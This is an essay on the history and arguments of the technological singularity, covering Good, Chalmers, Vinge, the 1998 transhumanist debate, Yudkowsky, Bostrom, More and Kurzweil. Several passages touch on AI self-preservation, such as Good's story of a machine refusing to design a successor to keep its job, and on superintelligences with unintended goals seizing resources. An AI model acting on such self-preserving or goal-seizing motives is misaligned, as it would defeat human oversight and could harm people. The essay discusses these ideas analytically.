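Thorstad's physical limits are similar. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly makes the chip overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers accepted that physics limits intelligence, but saw little reason to think that human brains are close to the limit, since it would be surprising if evolution had reached it so recently. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that machines can't get far beyond us, but a weaker one to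 Thorstad's claim that growth will slow as the limits approach, because growth can slow long before it stops.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

The table depends on the assumption that a single number can describe a machine's intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes the objections of the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who questioned how anyone would measure intelligence for this purpose. Others doubt that one general intelligence exists, or that the idea applies to machines.

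Chalmers replied that the argument doesn't need to assume that all abilities improve together. It needs some ability G, perhaps programming, that improves the creation of systems with more of G. Increases in G must also lead to increases in other abilities that people care about, which he called H. A machine that gets much better at programming might also get better at science, but Chalmers thought it far from obvious that it would become wiser. So an intelligence explosion could occur but be narrower than Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity.

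The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's last objection, that intelligence rises much more slowly than its inputs. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

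For games, the result depends partly on how people measure skill. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. A steady rise in Elo points is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is the true one. Chalmers noted that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails.

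Thorstad's challenge still applies. Anyone who prefers a scale on which machines improve exponentially has to show that a gain on that scale brings an equal gain in designing better machines, and winning more chess games does not show this. The useful measurement is how much faster or better AI research becomes when the previous generation of AI helps with it.

Walsh also asked why the human level should be special. In principle it isn't, and Chalmers pointed out that a much less intelligent system could start the loop if it could improve itself. But people are the clearest example of a system that can build intelligent machines, so machines might be expected to take over that work when they reach the human level.

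### Defeaters

Chalmers thought the motives of people or machines were a more likely obstacle than diminishing returns. Governments might ban the research, or the machines might decide that creating successors was against their interests. Good had come across the second possibility in a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He thought such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

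When Chalmers discussed the argument at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first. Their view suggests why a ban would be difficult, but it is weak evidence of what governments would do once the danger looked close.

The qualification "absent defeaters" makes Chalmers's conclusion much more cautious than Good's forecast, but also harder to test. Chalmers counted shortages of resources among the defeaters, but admitted that the line between unfavourable circumstances and a missing ability is blurry. If a shortage of chips or electricity ended the loop, Thorstad could say that a bottleneck had refuted the hypothesis, and Chalmers could say that a defeater had intervened. The difference hardly matters to anyone who wants to know whether to expect a threshold.

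### Enhancement and the machine that works alone

Human enhancement plays no part in Good's intelligence explosion, because the machines do all the designing. But he expected people and computers to work in very close partnership before it began. In chess, for example, the computer would supply speed and accuracy, and the person would supply imagination. He hoped that the feats of such partnerships by about 1980 would attract large grants for building the ultraintelligent machine.

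Chalmers gave enhancement a slightly larger role. He accepted that people with improved brains might start an explosion, but expected biological tissue to limit their speed, and perhaps their intelligence, so that enhancement would be "at best a first stage" before wholly artificial systems took over. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the transhumanist philosopher David Pearce (2012) gives enhancement the main role. In his account, "organic robots", meaning living beings like us, rewrite their own genetic code and gradually become superintelligent. Chalmers's formula would also cover them, since G can measure a person's ability as easily as a machine's.

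## Vinge's 1993 essay and its four routes to superhuman intelligence

Good's intelligence explosion needs a machine to start it. Vernor Vinge allowed that an improved person could start it too. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that technology would create minds greater than human ones and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His singularity combines two senses of the word, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon.

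### The 1983 article

In an interview excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a 900-word article about it in the magazine *Omni*. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a point as opaque to us as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he argued that his fellow science fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

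Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that in 1983 Vinge was surer of the outcome than of the process, which he thought nobody could yet predict. Ten years later he had several candidate processes, and he argued that nobody would stop them because every advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Fisher and Severini take him to have claimed that the singularity is inevitable, but he claimed that it will happen if it can, and he spent part of the essay on how it might turn out to be impossible.

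### The four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which science might produce superhuman intelligence:

1. **Computers.** Somebody builds a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
2. **Networks.** A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
3. **Interfaces.** The link between a person and a computer becomes so close that the user reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
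4. **Biology.** Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

The interface and biological routes are forms of human enhancement. The network route is a mixed case, because the users would be part of the new entity but none of them would need to become smarter.

Vinge thought that having several routes was a further reason for confidence, but this holds only if the routes can fail separately. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76%. If one common obstacle could block all four, that chance might be little better than 30%. Vinge said that the first three routes depended on better computer hardware. In notes from 2003, published with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he added that the fourth, biology, did too, indirectly.

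### Why amplification looked easier

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" to mean reaching superhuman intelligence by improving people, or people joined to computers. He thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Engineers who start with a person only have to add to what is there, whereas AI researchers have to work out what people are and then build a machine with all the same abilities. He guessed that even in 1993, someone with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test.

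Much of the research he proposed was within reach of an ordinary computer science department:

- chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer
- software that lets artists and machines share the creative work
- decision-support programs that take guidance from the user as well as giving it
- access to computers and networks away from a desk
- office networks that make a team more effective than its members
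- the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought was moving fastest and might bring the singularity before anything else

Other projects joined computers to nerves. Vinge thought a direct brain link of only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding such a channel to the brain's existing ones would be harder still. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection as they formed.

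The argument that amplification is easier rests on the weak premise that AI researchers must understand a mind before they can build one. Today's language models learn from vast collections of text, as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman describes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and their makers did not first have to work out how people think. Vinge saw this possibility before most people did. In his notes for a conference of computer systems researchers, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005), he expected that the largest software projects would outgrow engineering and that programming would come to resemble evolution, embryology or teaching.

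Amplification can also stop working once the computer far surpasses its human partner, as happened in chess. A good player with a 1990s program could improve on the program's play. Programs kept improving while human players did not, and they are now so much stronger than any grandmaster that a human partner has little to add. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, made a similar point about networks, whose human side stops at a few billion people while the machine side has "a lot more headroom".

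### Why the results frightened him

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it. After going through the projects, he was no longer sure. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and Vinge thought a mind designed from scratch might be much more benign. His friend Mike Gannis made the same case in a joke that Vinge repeated in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*. Gannis said that if people were about to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first.

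The contrast with machines looks weaker now than it did in 1993, because a model trained on human writing is not designed from nothing, and that writing includes a great deal about deadly competition.

Vinge suggested two ways to reduce the danger from enhanced people. Governments can't reliably ban secret military research on amplification, so he wanted much more of the work to happen in public. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any individual. In 2010 he still thought that an abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, but that a gradual one was possible.

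Vinge also had a more philosophical worry about what success would do to the person who achieved it. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop", so to live indefinitely it would have to grow. After enough growth, it might have little fellow feeling for the person it used to be. Minds with very fast connections could also copy and merge parts of themselves. Becoming an immortal, amplified being would satisfy most transhumanist aims but might not preserve the person who had them.

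### The prediction horizon

Forecasters can say something about the next fifty years because they know roughly what people want and can invent. Vinge argued that this knowledge no longer helps once minds greater than ours do the inventing, so the results are in some sense unknowable. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, compared our position to that of a flatworm trying to imagine opera.

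Vinge called a humanlike mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". At a million times human speed, it would do 114 years of thinking in an hour, but its thoughts would be of a familiar kind. He reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand dog years, would ever reach a human insight.

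Even a strongly superhuman mind would face constraints that people can work out in advance. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, that delay would feel like more than 18 hours, so it would have good reason to keep its parts close together. Energy and materials would still be limited, so a mind would have to choose among its aims, and several minds might compete. A black hole is also a poor metaphor for total ignorance. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, explains the metaphor with Stephen Hawking's remark that prediction would break down at the singularity in the centre, but astronomers predict the orbits of stars near a black hole very well.

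Vinge relied on such constraints himself. He expected immortality to last only as long as minds could keep the universe going, and he predicted that they would communicate at far higher bandwidth than speech. By 2005 he was describing the world after the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable" than the results of earlier inventions, which is a weaker claim than calling it unknowable. (Several of the people who debated the essay with him in 1998 had attacked the stronger version.)

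The weaker claim holds up, and it covers what people would most want to know. Physics and scarcity limit what greater minds can do but don't determine what they will want. With a finite supply of energy, they could look after people or take all of it for themselves. Somebody who knew their goals could predict much more, like the spectator who bets on Deep Blue.

### The date window in December 2026

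Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave definite years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years promising it within thirty years.

Vinge based his window mainly on the trend in hardware. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of a human brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032. Some thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in 2012 and the larger one in 2058. Vinge expected the software to take longer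 than the hardware, but he stood by his window in 2003 and again in 2010.

Four years of Vinge's forecast period remain, and computers are by far the closest of the four routes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. As many as 10,000 AI agents had worked on it together. It is unclear whether any of these systems is awake, but Vinge's argument depends only on their intelligence. However, his later definition requires minds that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", not only in mathematics.

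Klainerman denies that AI is near this point. He argues that present systems pursue objectives that people set and don't come close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He asks what objective could lead a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. This is a fair question about how such a machine would work, but a weak argument that nobody can build one, because natural selection had no objective of discovering calculus and still produced people who discovered it. Whether he is right to doubt the acceleration depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which mathematical proofs don't measure.

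The Internet has spread knowledge widely, but no network of people and computers has become a single mind. The closest thing to Vinge's second route may be a large team of AI agents, but such a team doesn't need human users, so it belongs under his first route, superhumanly intelligent computers.

Interfaces are harder to judge because Vinge gave no test for when a user counts as superhuman. Smartphones achieved his aim of computing away from a desk. If the standard is written intelligence tests, as it was for Vinge in 1993, anyone with a phone and a good AI system might already qualify, though they would be no cleverer without the phone. If the machine has to become part of the user's thinking, as with a brain implant, nobody has become superhuman this way. Implants so far mainly restore abilities that patients have lost.

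The biological route has almost no chance of producing superhuman intelligence by 2030 through embryos, since a child born today will be four then. Drugs or gene therapy for adults could work faster, but none has raised anyone's intelligence above the human range. Vinge seems to have lost interest in this route. In a 2008 essay, according to Gizmodo's summary, he still included better brains among five scenarios, any of which he thought possible by 2030. He left better brains out of his 2010 list and remarked that in this context "biological life doesn't have legs".

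### A future without a singularity

Vinge came to think that the strongest argument against his forecast concerned software, because computers might become as powerful as brains without anyone learning to organise their parts. He proposed a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Going from a thousand units of computing power to a million would only double what the software could do. Thorstad later raised an objection of the same form, that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance.

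In his 2007 talk Vinge imagined what would follow. Huge software projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them, demand for faster chips disappears, and Moore's law ends before chips reach their physical limits. By 2040, elderly nerds in care homes are asking where the singularity is. Vinge called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and described three scenarios that could come after it. In the first, the great powers return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, and it ends in catastrophe. In the second, population falls peacefully and everyone enjoys a high standard of living for thousands of years. In the third, which he found much more plausible than the second, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers.

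The early symptoms, such as nobody being able to find a use for better hardware, haven't appeared. OpenAI spent many millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem.

This future also includes human enhancement. Vinge argued that research into longer life might be some of the most important work for humanity's survival, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would plan further ahead and remember past disasters first-hand. He also thought the species would probably become something greater over tens of thousands of years, even without a singularity.

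### Enhancement as a route

For Vinge, raising human intelligence far enough is a route to the singularity, while longer life is either a result of it or a separate project. A person amplified well beyond everyone else would create the prediction horizon even if no machine could think for itself. In 2010, however, Vinge described many enthusiasts' hope that people who grew smarter along with events might find the singularity as easy to follow as past technological revolutions. That hope depends on human enhancement keeping pace with the machines, which are well ahead as of December 2026.

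## How transhumanists argued over the singularity, 1998 to 2007

Transhumanists took up Vinge's 1993 essay eagerly, but within five years they disagreed about most of it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity wandered too widely for anyone to examine one claim for long. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, the transhumanist group around Max More.

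### Hanson on growth

Vinge expected smarter minds to produce still smarter ones, faster each time. Hanson pointed out a hidden assumption that making a mind 1% smarter stays equally hard however smart it already is. If engineers make the easy improvements first, each further 1% is harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so extra years bring smaller gains. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but the rise didn't speed up. Computers made engineers far more productive for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design work got harder too.

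These examples are weaker than they look, because none of them is a complete loop. People with higher IQ scores did not design the brains of the next generation. Chips come closest, since each generation of computers helped engineers design the next, but people still did most of the thinking.

Hanson also distinguished a jump in output from a rise in the growth rate. If a faster kind of mind made all calculations cheaper in an economy growing by 3% a year, output might jump by 20%, but growth would then return to 3%. Growth itself would speed up only if such improvements kept coming, and Vinge needed to show that they would.

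Hanson thought much faster growth was possible. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) describes a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience limits how much they invest, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in roughly another century and a half, and a new technology could bring it forward only by greatly raising the return on investment. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson wrote that human-level machine intelligence could produce a singularity, by which he meant accelerating change. His argument doesn't need machines that are smarter than people.

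Another commentator, Alexander Chislenko, distrusted forecasts made by extending growth curves. He had once calculated when his son would be as tall as a giraffe if the boy's height kept doubling every five years. Forecasters had watched population until it slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. He suspected that people always pick the quantity that is just about to peak, then read all of history as preparation for it. Computing power is a counterexample so far, because it has kept growing for nearly three decades since he wrote.

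### Bostrom on prediction

Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for three different claims: that superintelligence will arrive, that progress will become almost vertical, and that nobody can know what follows. He accepted that the first two might be true but doubted the third. If nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody could tell which present actions would help make it go well, so nobody would have any reason to try.

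Bostrom offered what he called the track hypothesis in place of the prediction horizon. A superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and enough power to reshape the world to fit them. Forecasters could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold when somebody builds the first one, and work out where each would lead. Bostrom granted that a serious mistake could give the machine values nobody intended. He thought a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe into park benches was implausible only because it is hard to see why anyone would build it.

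That exception now seems too reassuring, because a developer who can't precisely control a machine's goals might build something like it by accident. The track hypothesis identifies what forecasters would need to know, but they can base a forecast on it only if the builders succeed.

Hanson had a different objection to the idea of a horizon beyond which people can't foresee the future. Vinge had compared people trying to understand greater minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already study many kinds of mind. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead we look, as it always has, rather than become unknowable at a certain point.

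### More's surge

Max More was sure that somebody would eventually build human-level AI. He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, and doubted even more that it would transform the world within days or weeks.

Max More pointed out that human-level intelligence already exists in people, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. A machine that thought like a person at enormous speed, he argued, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a real superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before reorganising their work enough for the productivity gains to appear. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", by which he meant progress that was faster than anyone was used to but continuous.

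Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. His answer in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) depends on three quantities: a machine's computing power, the efficiency of its program, and the intelligence that results from both. A smarter machine can make its own program more efficient, which makes it smarter still, and the size of those gains determines whether the self-improvement stalls or accelerates.

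Yudkowsky expected a machine to stall when it could tune its program but did not yet understand the program's overall design. Once it did, he predicted a "sharp snap upwards" that would carry it straight past the human level. He argued that a machine with every human ability would already be superhuman, because it would also keep a computer's speed and accuracy. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondering where to put his queen and checking a million moves in a fraction of a second.

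Yudkowsky also offered an argument for More's side. All people have roughly similar intelligence, which might mean that minds in general get stuck at about this level. He replied that genes, not people, wire human brains, through a process far simpler than human thought. The human level therefore shows where that process stopped, not where a self-designing mind would stop. This is a good reply to one reason for expecting a stall, but it gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in intelligence. Yudkowsky conceded several times that More could be right, and put the longest plausible stall at ten years.

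AI has since surpassed people in one field after another over a period of years, which looks closer to More's surge than to Yudkowsky's snap. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because his snap begins only when a machine can redesign itself.

The two sides did not reach agreement. On 15 September Vinge ranked the possible outcomes. His first was a very fast takeoff from a network of many small computers, and his second was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage complex software. Amplified humans tied for third with a gentle merging of people and machines into one global system. Hanson gave up the next day, writing that he had hoped for a definite concept to test but that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

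### The wall and the surge in 2002

Four years later, More and Kurzweil compared their expectations in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002). By then, More distinguished a wall that blocks prediction, a takeover by AI that leaves people behind, and the surge, which he did expect. He was also now willing to call the surge a singularity. He expected it to be brief by historical standards and to end in a condition that present humans might not understand.

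Kurzweil thought only a small mathematical step separated exponential growth from growth that becomes infinite at a definite date. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the power of a computer at a given price. Suppose knowledge accumulates at a rate set by that power, so that dW/dt = V. If power rises in proportion to knowledge (V = W, leaving out constants), growth is exponential. The roboticist Hans Moravec had objected that the gains from independent inventions multiply. Three inventions that each double a computer's power make it eight times as powerful, while adding the gains would make it only four times as powerful. Moravec therefore proposed V = exp(W), which makes computer power infinite at a definite date.

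Kurzweil and Moravec agreed that the truth lay between the two formulas. Kurzweil then noticed that if spending on computers also grew in proportion to knowledge (W), total computing power would grow as W². In Ord's equation this raises r from 1 to 2, so growth is no longer exponential but becomes infinite in a finite time. A forecaster who extends the exponential and one who expects a mathematical singularity may therefore disagree only about how inventions combine, and neither Kurzweil nor Moravec had the data to settle that question.

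More and Kurzweil gave similar dates. More's best guess was around the middle of the century, with 2020 as the earliest date and 2100 as the probable latest, and Kurzweil said 2045. Kurzweil remarked that they might be only five years apart.

Max More and Ray Kurzweil disagreed much more about the order of events. More thought it fairly likely that people would achieve extremely long lives before superintelligence, and he expected biology to improve human intelligence in the early stages. Kurzweil put human-level AI first, by 2029. People and machines would grow together only after that, in what he called a transhumanist period, which would soon give way to a posthuman one. As of December 2026, Kurzweil's order looks more accurate. AI systems now outdo most people at many kinds of intellectual work, while nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122.

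More also worried about how the forecast affected people who believed it. He knew advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. He called people who waited for the singularity to save them "Passive Singularitarians".

### Future shock levels

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote *Future Shock Levels*, a short essay that sorts future technologies into levels by how startling they are. A person's level is the highest one whose technologies they can consider without fear or blind enthusiasm.

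| Level | Contents | Typical people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| 1 | Virtual reality, living to 100 | Programmers, early adopters |
| 2 | Medical immortality, major genetic engineering, travel between planets | Science fiction fans |
| 3 | Human-equivalent AI, uploading (copying a mind into a computer), modest intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology | Extropians and other transhumanists |
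| 4 | The singularity, minds vastly beyond ours, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky advised against explaining an idea more than one level above the listener's own. Someone still uneasy about virtual reality could cope with medical immortality, but uploading would frighten them.

The table places the end of ageing two levels below the singularity, and uploading and modest enhancement one level below it. On this scale, transhumanists who wanted those things were asking for something less startling than the singularity. Readers could easily take the scale for a timetable in which people first stop ageing, then enhance and upload themselves, and finally reach the singularity.

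Ranking technologies by how shocking they seem has poorly predicted the order in which they arrive. AI that matches experts in many fields is at level 3 and has largely arrived, whereas stopping ageing is at level 2 and medicine has not achieved it. Uploading is at level 3 along with human-equivalent AI, but nobody has uploaded a person. There is no reason to expect the more shocking technologies to be harder to build. Immortality is easy to imagine because everyone knows what it is like to be alive, but that doesn't help anyone repair an ageing cell.

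Yudkowsky had meant the scale as a measure of what no longer shocked people, not as a timetable. In a message to the list in 2000, he complained that most people used it to describe what fascinated them. Others treated a higher level as a sign of being right. In a discussion of *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a former Singularitarian pointed out that only people at the higher levels believed this. He added that he was comfortable discussing the wildest scenario without believing that it would happen.

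### The Singularitarians

Unlike transhumanists who merely expected a singularity, the people in the bottom row of the table wanted to bring it about. In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky said that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", and he called the year a target, not a prediction.

Yudkowsky's reasons were partly philosophical. He argued that if moral questions have true answers, much more intelligent beings will be better at finding those answers and acting on them, so the safest goal is to create such beings. He admitted that if morality is only a matter of preference, he "could be suicidally wrong". Bostrom had rejected the same idea in the same discussion, arguing that a superintelligence need not adopt a worthy goal, because intelligence alone doesn't decide what a mind wants. A mind that understood ethics perfectly could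 still have making park benches as its goal. Bostrom had the better argument, and Yudkowsky himself later worked on the problem of giving machines goals that are safe for people.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the singularity and proposed an institution to pursue it. The Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in July 2000. Its founders dropped much of the plan, including a scheme to start an AI industry.

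The wider movement gave the singularity a smaller place. One of the 36 questions in Bostrom's *Transhumanist FAQ* (2003) is about it, and the formal definition of transhumanism there does not mention it. According to the FAQ, anyone who stayed healthy indefinitely and kept gaining memories, skills and intelligence would probably become posthuman. This route does not require crossing a threshold such as the singularity. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) records that some transhumanists thought a singularity likely, while others doubted that progress in AI would ever bring a sudden change.

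### What the members believed

The World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and Pearce had founded in the late 1990s, surveyed its members several times. More than 1,100 people answered in 2004 and 2005, according to Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views*. James Hughes, a sociologist, used the answers to find ten statements that people could use to test whether they were transhumanists. The ten with the most agreement included these:

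- People have a right to use technology to extend their abilities (95%).
- It would be good if people became many times more intelligent (92%).
- It would be good if people could live for hundreds of years or longer (80%).
- The respondent would consider uploading if there were no other way to survive as a conscious person (78%).

None of the ten items concerns a singularity, and 96% of the respondents agreed with at least half of them, so a member could easily pass the test without expecting a singularity. Nine items are about values or what the respondent would choose, and only one, on where human progress will come from, is about what the future will bring.

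In the association's 2007 survey, almost a third of the members expected new technologies to cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040", according to *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008). Only 46% believed that humans and posthumans could live together in one society. Jesse Reynolds, a critic of the movement, concluded that many transhumanists happily promote technologies they expect to do great harm, and that most foresee serious conflict.

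Both conclusions are too strong. "Cataclysmic" can mean violent upheaval or just a very large change, and people who expect an upheaval may promote a technology because they hope to steer it. Some of the other 54% may have been unsure rather than expecting conflict. The forecast question also doesn't mention machine intelligence, so the third of respondents who agreed may have had any of the three senses of singularity in mind, or none.

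Wording matters a great deal in such polls. When readers of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Hughes directed, later chose among several statements about the future, only 6% picked the one that called a singularity "certain" before mid-century. IEET's *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* warned that the poll did not measure how many readers agreed with each statement.

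In its 2013 survey, the institute asked readers of its website directly about transhumanism and Singularitarianism. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, found that almost half of the respondents supported both to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism alone, and a third supported neither. These groups account for nearly everyone, so hardly any Singularitarians rejected transhumanism, but about a third of transhumanists did not support Singularitarianism. The respondents are not a fair sample of either movement, but this lopsided pattern fits the earlier surveys.

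Even supporters of Singularitarianism disagreed about what it meant. Only 52% of them expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else.

### The dispute over a single ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the movements are closely connected despite such differences. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they group seven currents under one acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (which looks to humanity's spread through the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say the seven share members, funders and a vision of a technological utopia, and descend from the early twentieth-century eugenics movement. They also argue that this vision drives the race to build general AI and diverts attention from the harm AI already does.

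Hughes and Eli Sennesh had objected in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023) that an earlier form of the argument treated a varied set of philosophies as one plot and left out their left-wing branches. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), also complained that the label lumps together people who disagree profoundly.

Gebru and Torres are right that the movements shared members. Bostrom, Hanson, More and Yudkowsky all took part in the 1998 discussion. Yudkowsky later started LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, and Bostrom's writing became a foundation of longtermism. But the four disagreed about how fast change would come, whether anyone could predict it and whether machines would be good. Hughes's 2013 survey also found political divisions. Among the technoprogressives, who want democratic control of new technology, 40% were indifferent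 to or opposed to Singularitarianism, while 58% of radical leftists supported it.

The claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics is harder to judge. Julian Huxley was a leading eugenicist, but the present transhumanist movement did not grow out of his work. Transhumanists defend individual choice about reproduction, which earlier eugenicists often denied people. Gebru and Torres reply that a programme to improve human beings can rank people by traits such as intelligence even when parents make the choices.

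Most of these objections don't refute their claim about influence, because a few rich believers could push the AI industry towards general AI even if transhumanists as a whole agreed on nothing. But showing that they did so requires evidence about money and decisions inside companies, which a list of movements with overlapping membership doesn't provide.

### Where each camp put enhancement

Most of the association's members saw human enhancement as a goal in its own right, unrelated to any singularity. Hughes reports that some Singularitarians, who shared the same hopes, argued that enhancement and every other human project were pointless compared with bringing about a quick and good singularity. If a friendly superintelligence could cure ageing in an afternoon, a career in ageing research would be a poor use of time. This argument depends entirely on when the singularity arrives, since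 people who die before then gain nothing from it.

For More, enhancement and the singularity were the same event, a surge in which people would become posthuman in stages, some further along than others. Kurzweil expected most enhancement to follow human-level AI and result from it. He still disliked More's phrase "the remaining human future", because he regarded what came afterwards as human too.

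Bostrom treated uploading as a second route to superintelligence, in case the software for AI proved too hard to write. With powerful enough hardware, the first superintelligences might then be copies of outstanding human brains running at high speed. Hanson also expected uploads, but thought that easy modifications to them would bring spurts of economic growth and no wall.

Yudkowsky accepted that the singularity might come through changes to the human brain. In that case, he wrote to the list in 1998, his description of self-improving AI would be "totally irrelevant". He thought that if he tried to get there by reprogramming his own neurons, he would accidentally cripple himself first.

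In September 1998, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more accurately see the singularity as a horizon, because it would recede as that person advanced. He still kept the word "singularity" because he expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human.

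## Kurzweil's forecast that humans merge with machines by 2045

Vinge thought the singularity might look like a receding horizon to people who became greater than human themselves. Ray Kurzweil made that transformation the centre of his forecast and gave it a date. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would then merge with them. He calls the merger the singularity, expects it in 2045, and has kept both dates. He expects it to come through accelerating change. According to the transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, an interviewer asked him in October 2024 whether he expected an intelligence explosion, and he said no, progress would be exponential instead.

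### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technological progress speeds up because engineers use the products of one stage to make the next. For example, they design new chips on computers that run on the previous generation. Success also attracts investment, so the industry spends more each year on the next improvement.

Progress in any single method follows an S-curve, flattening as the method nears its limits. According to Kurzweil's law, engineers then switch to a new method, and the successive S-curves together form one long exponential. In computing he counted five methods: the electromechanical machines that processed the 1890 United States census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one that Moore's law describes.

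Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This is faster than exponential growth, and he fitted the data with a formula in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

The switch to a new method is the weakest step in the argument. Computing has made such a switch four times, but nothing guarantees that a successor will exist or be worth paying for. Passenger aircraft went from propellers to jets to Concorde, then back to slower jets because they were cheaper to fly. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Two decades after he made that forecast, the best machines on his chart still used integrated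 circuits.

### From cheap computing to 2029 and 2045

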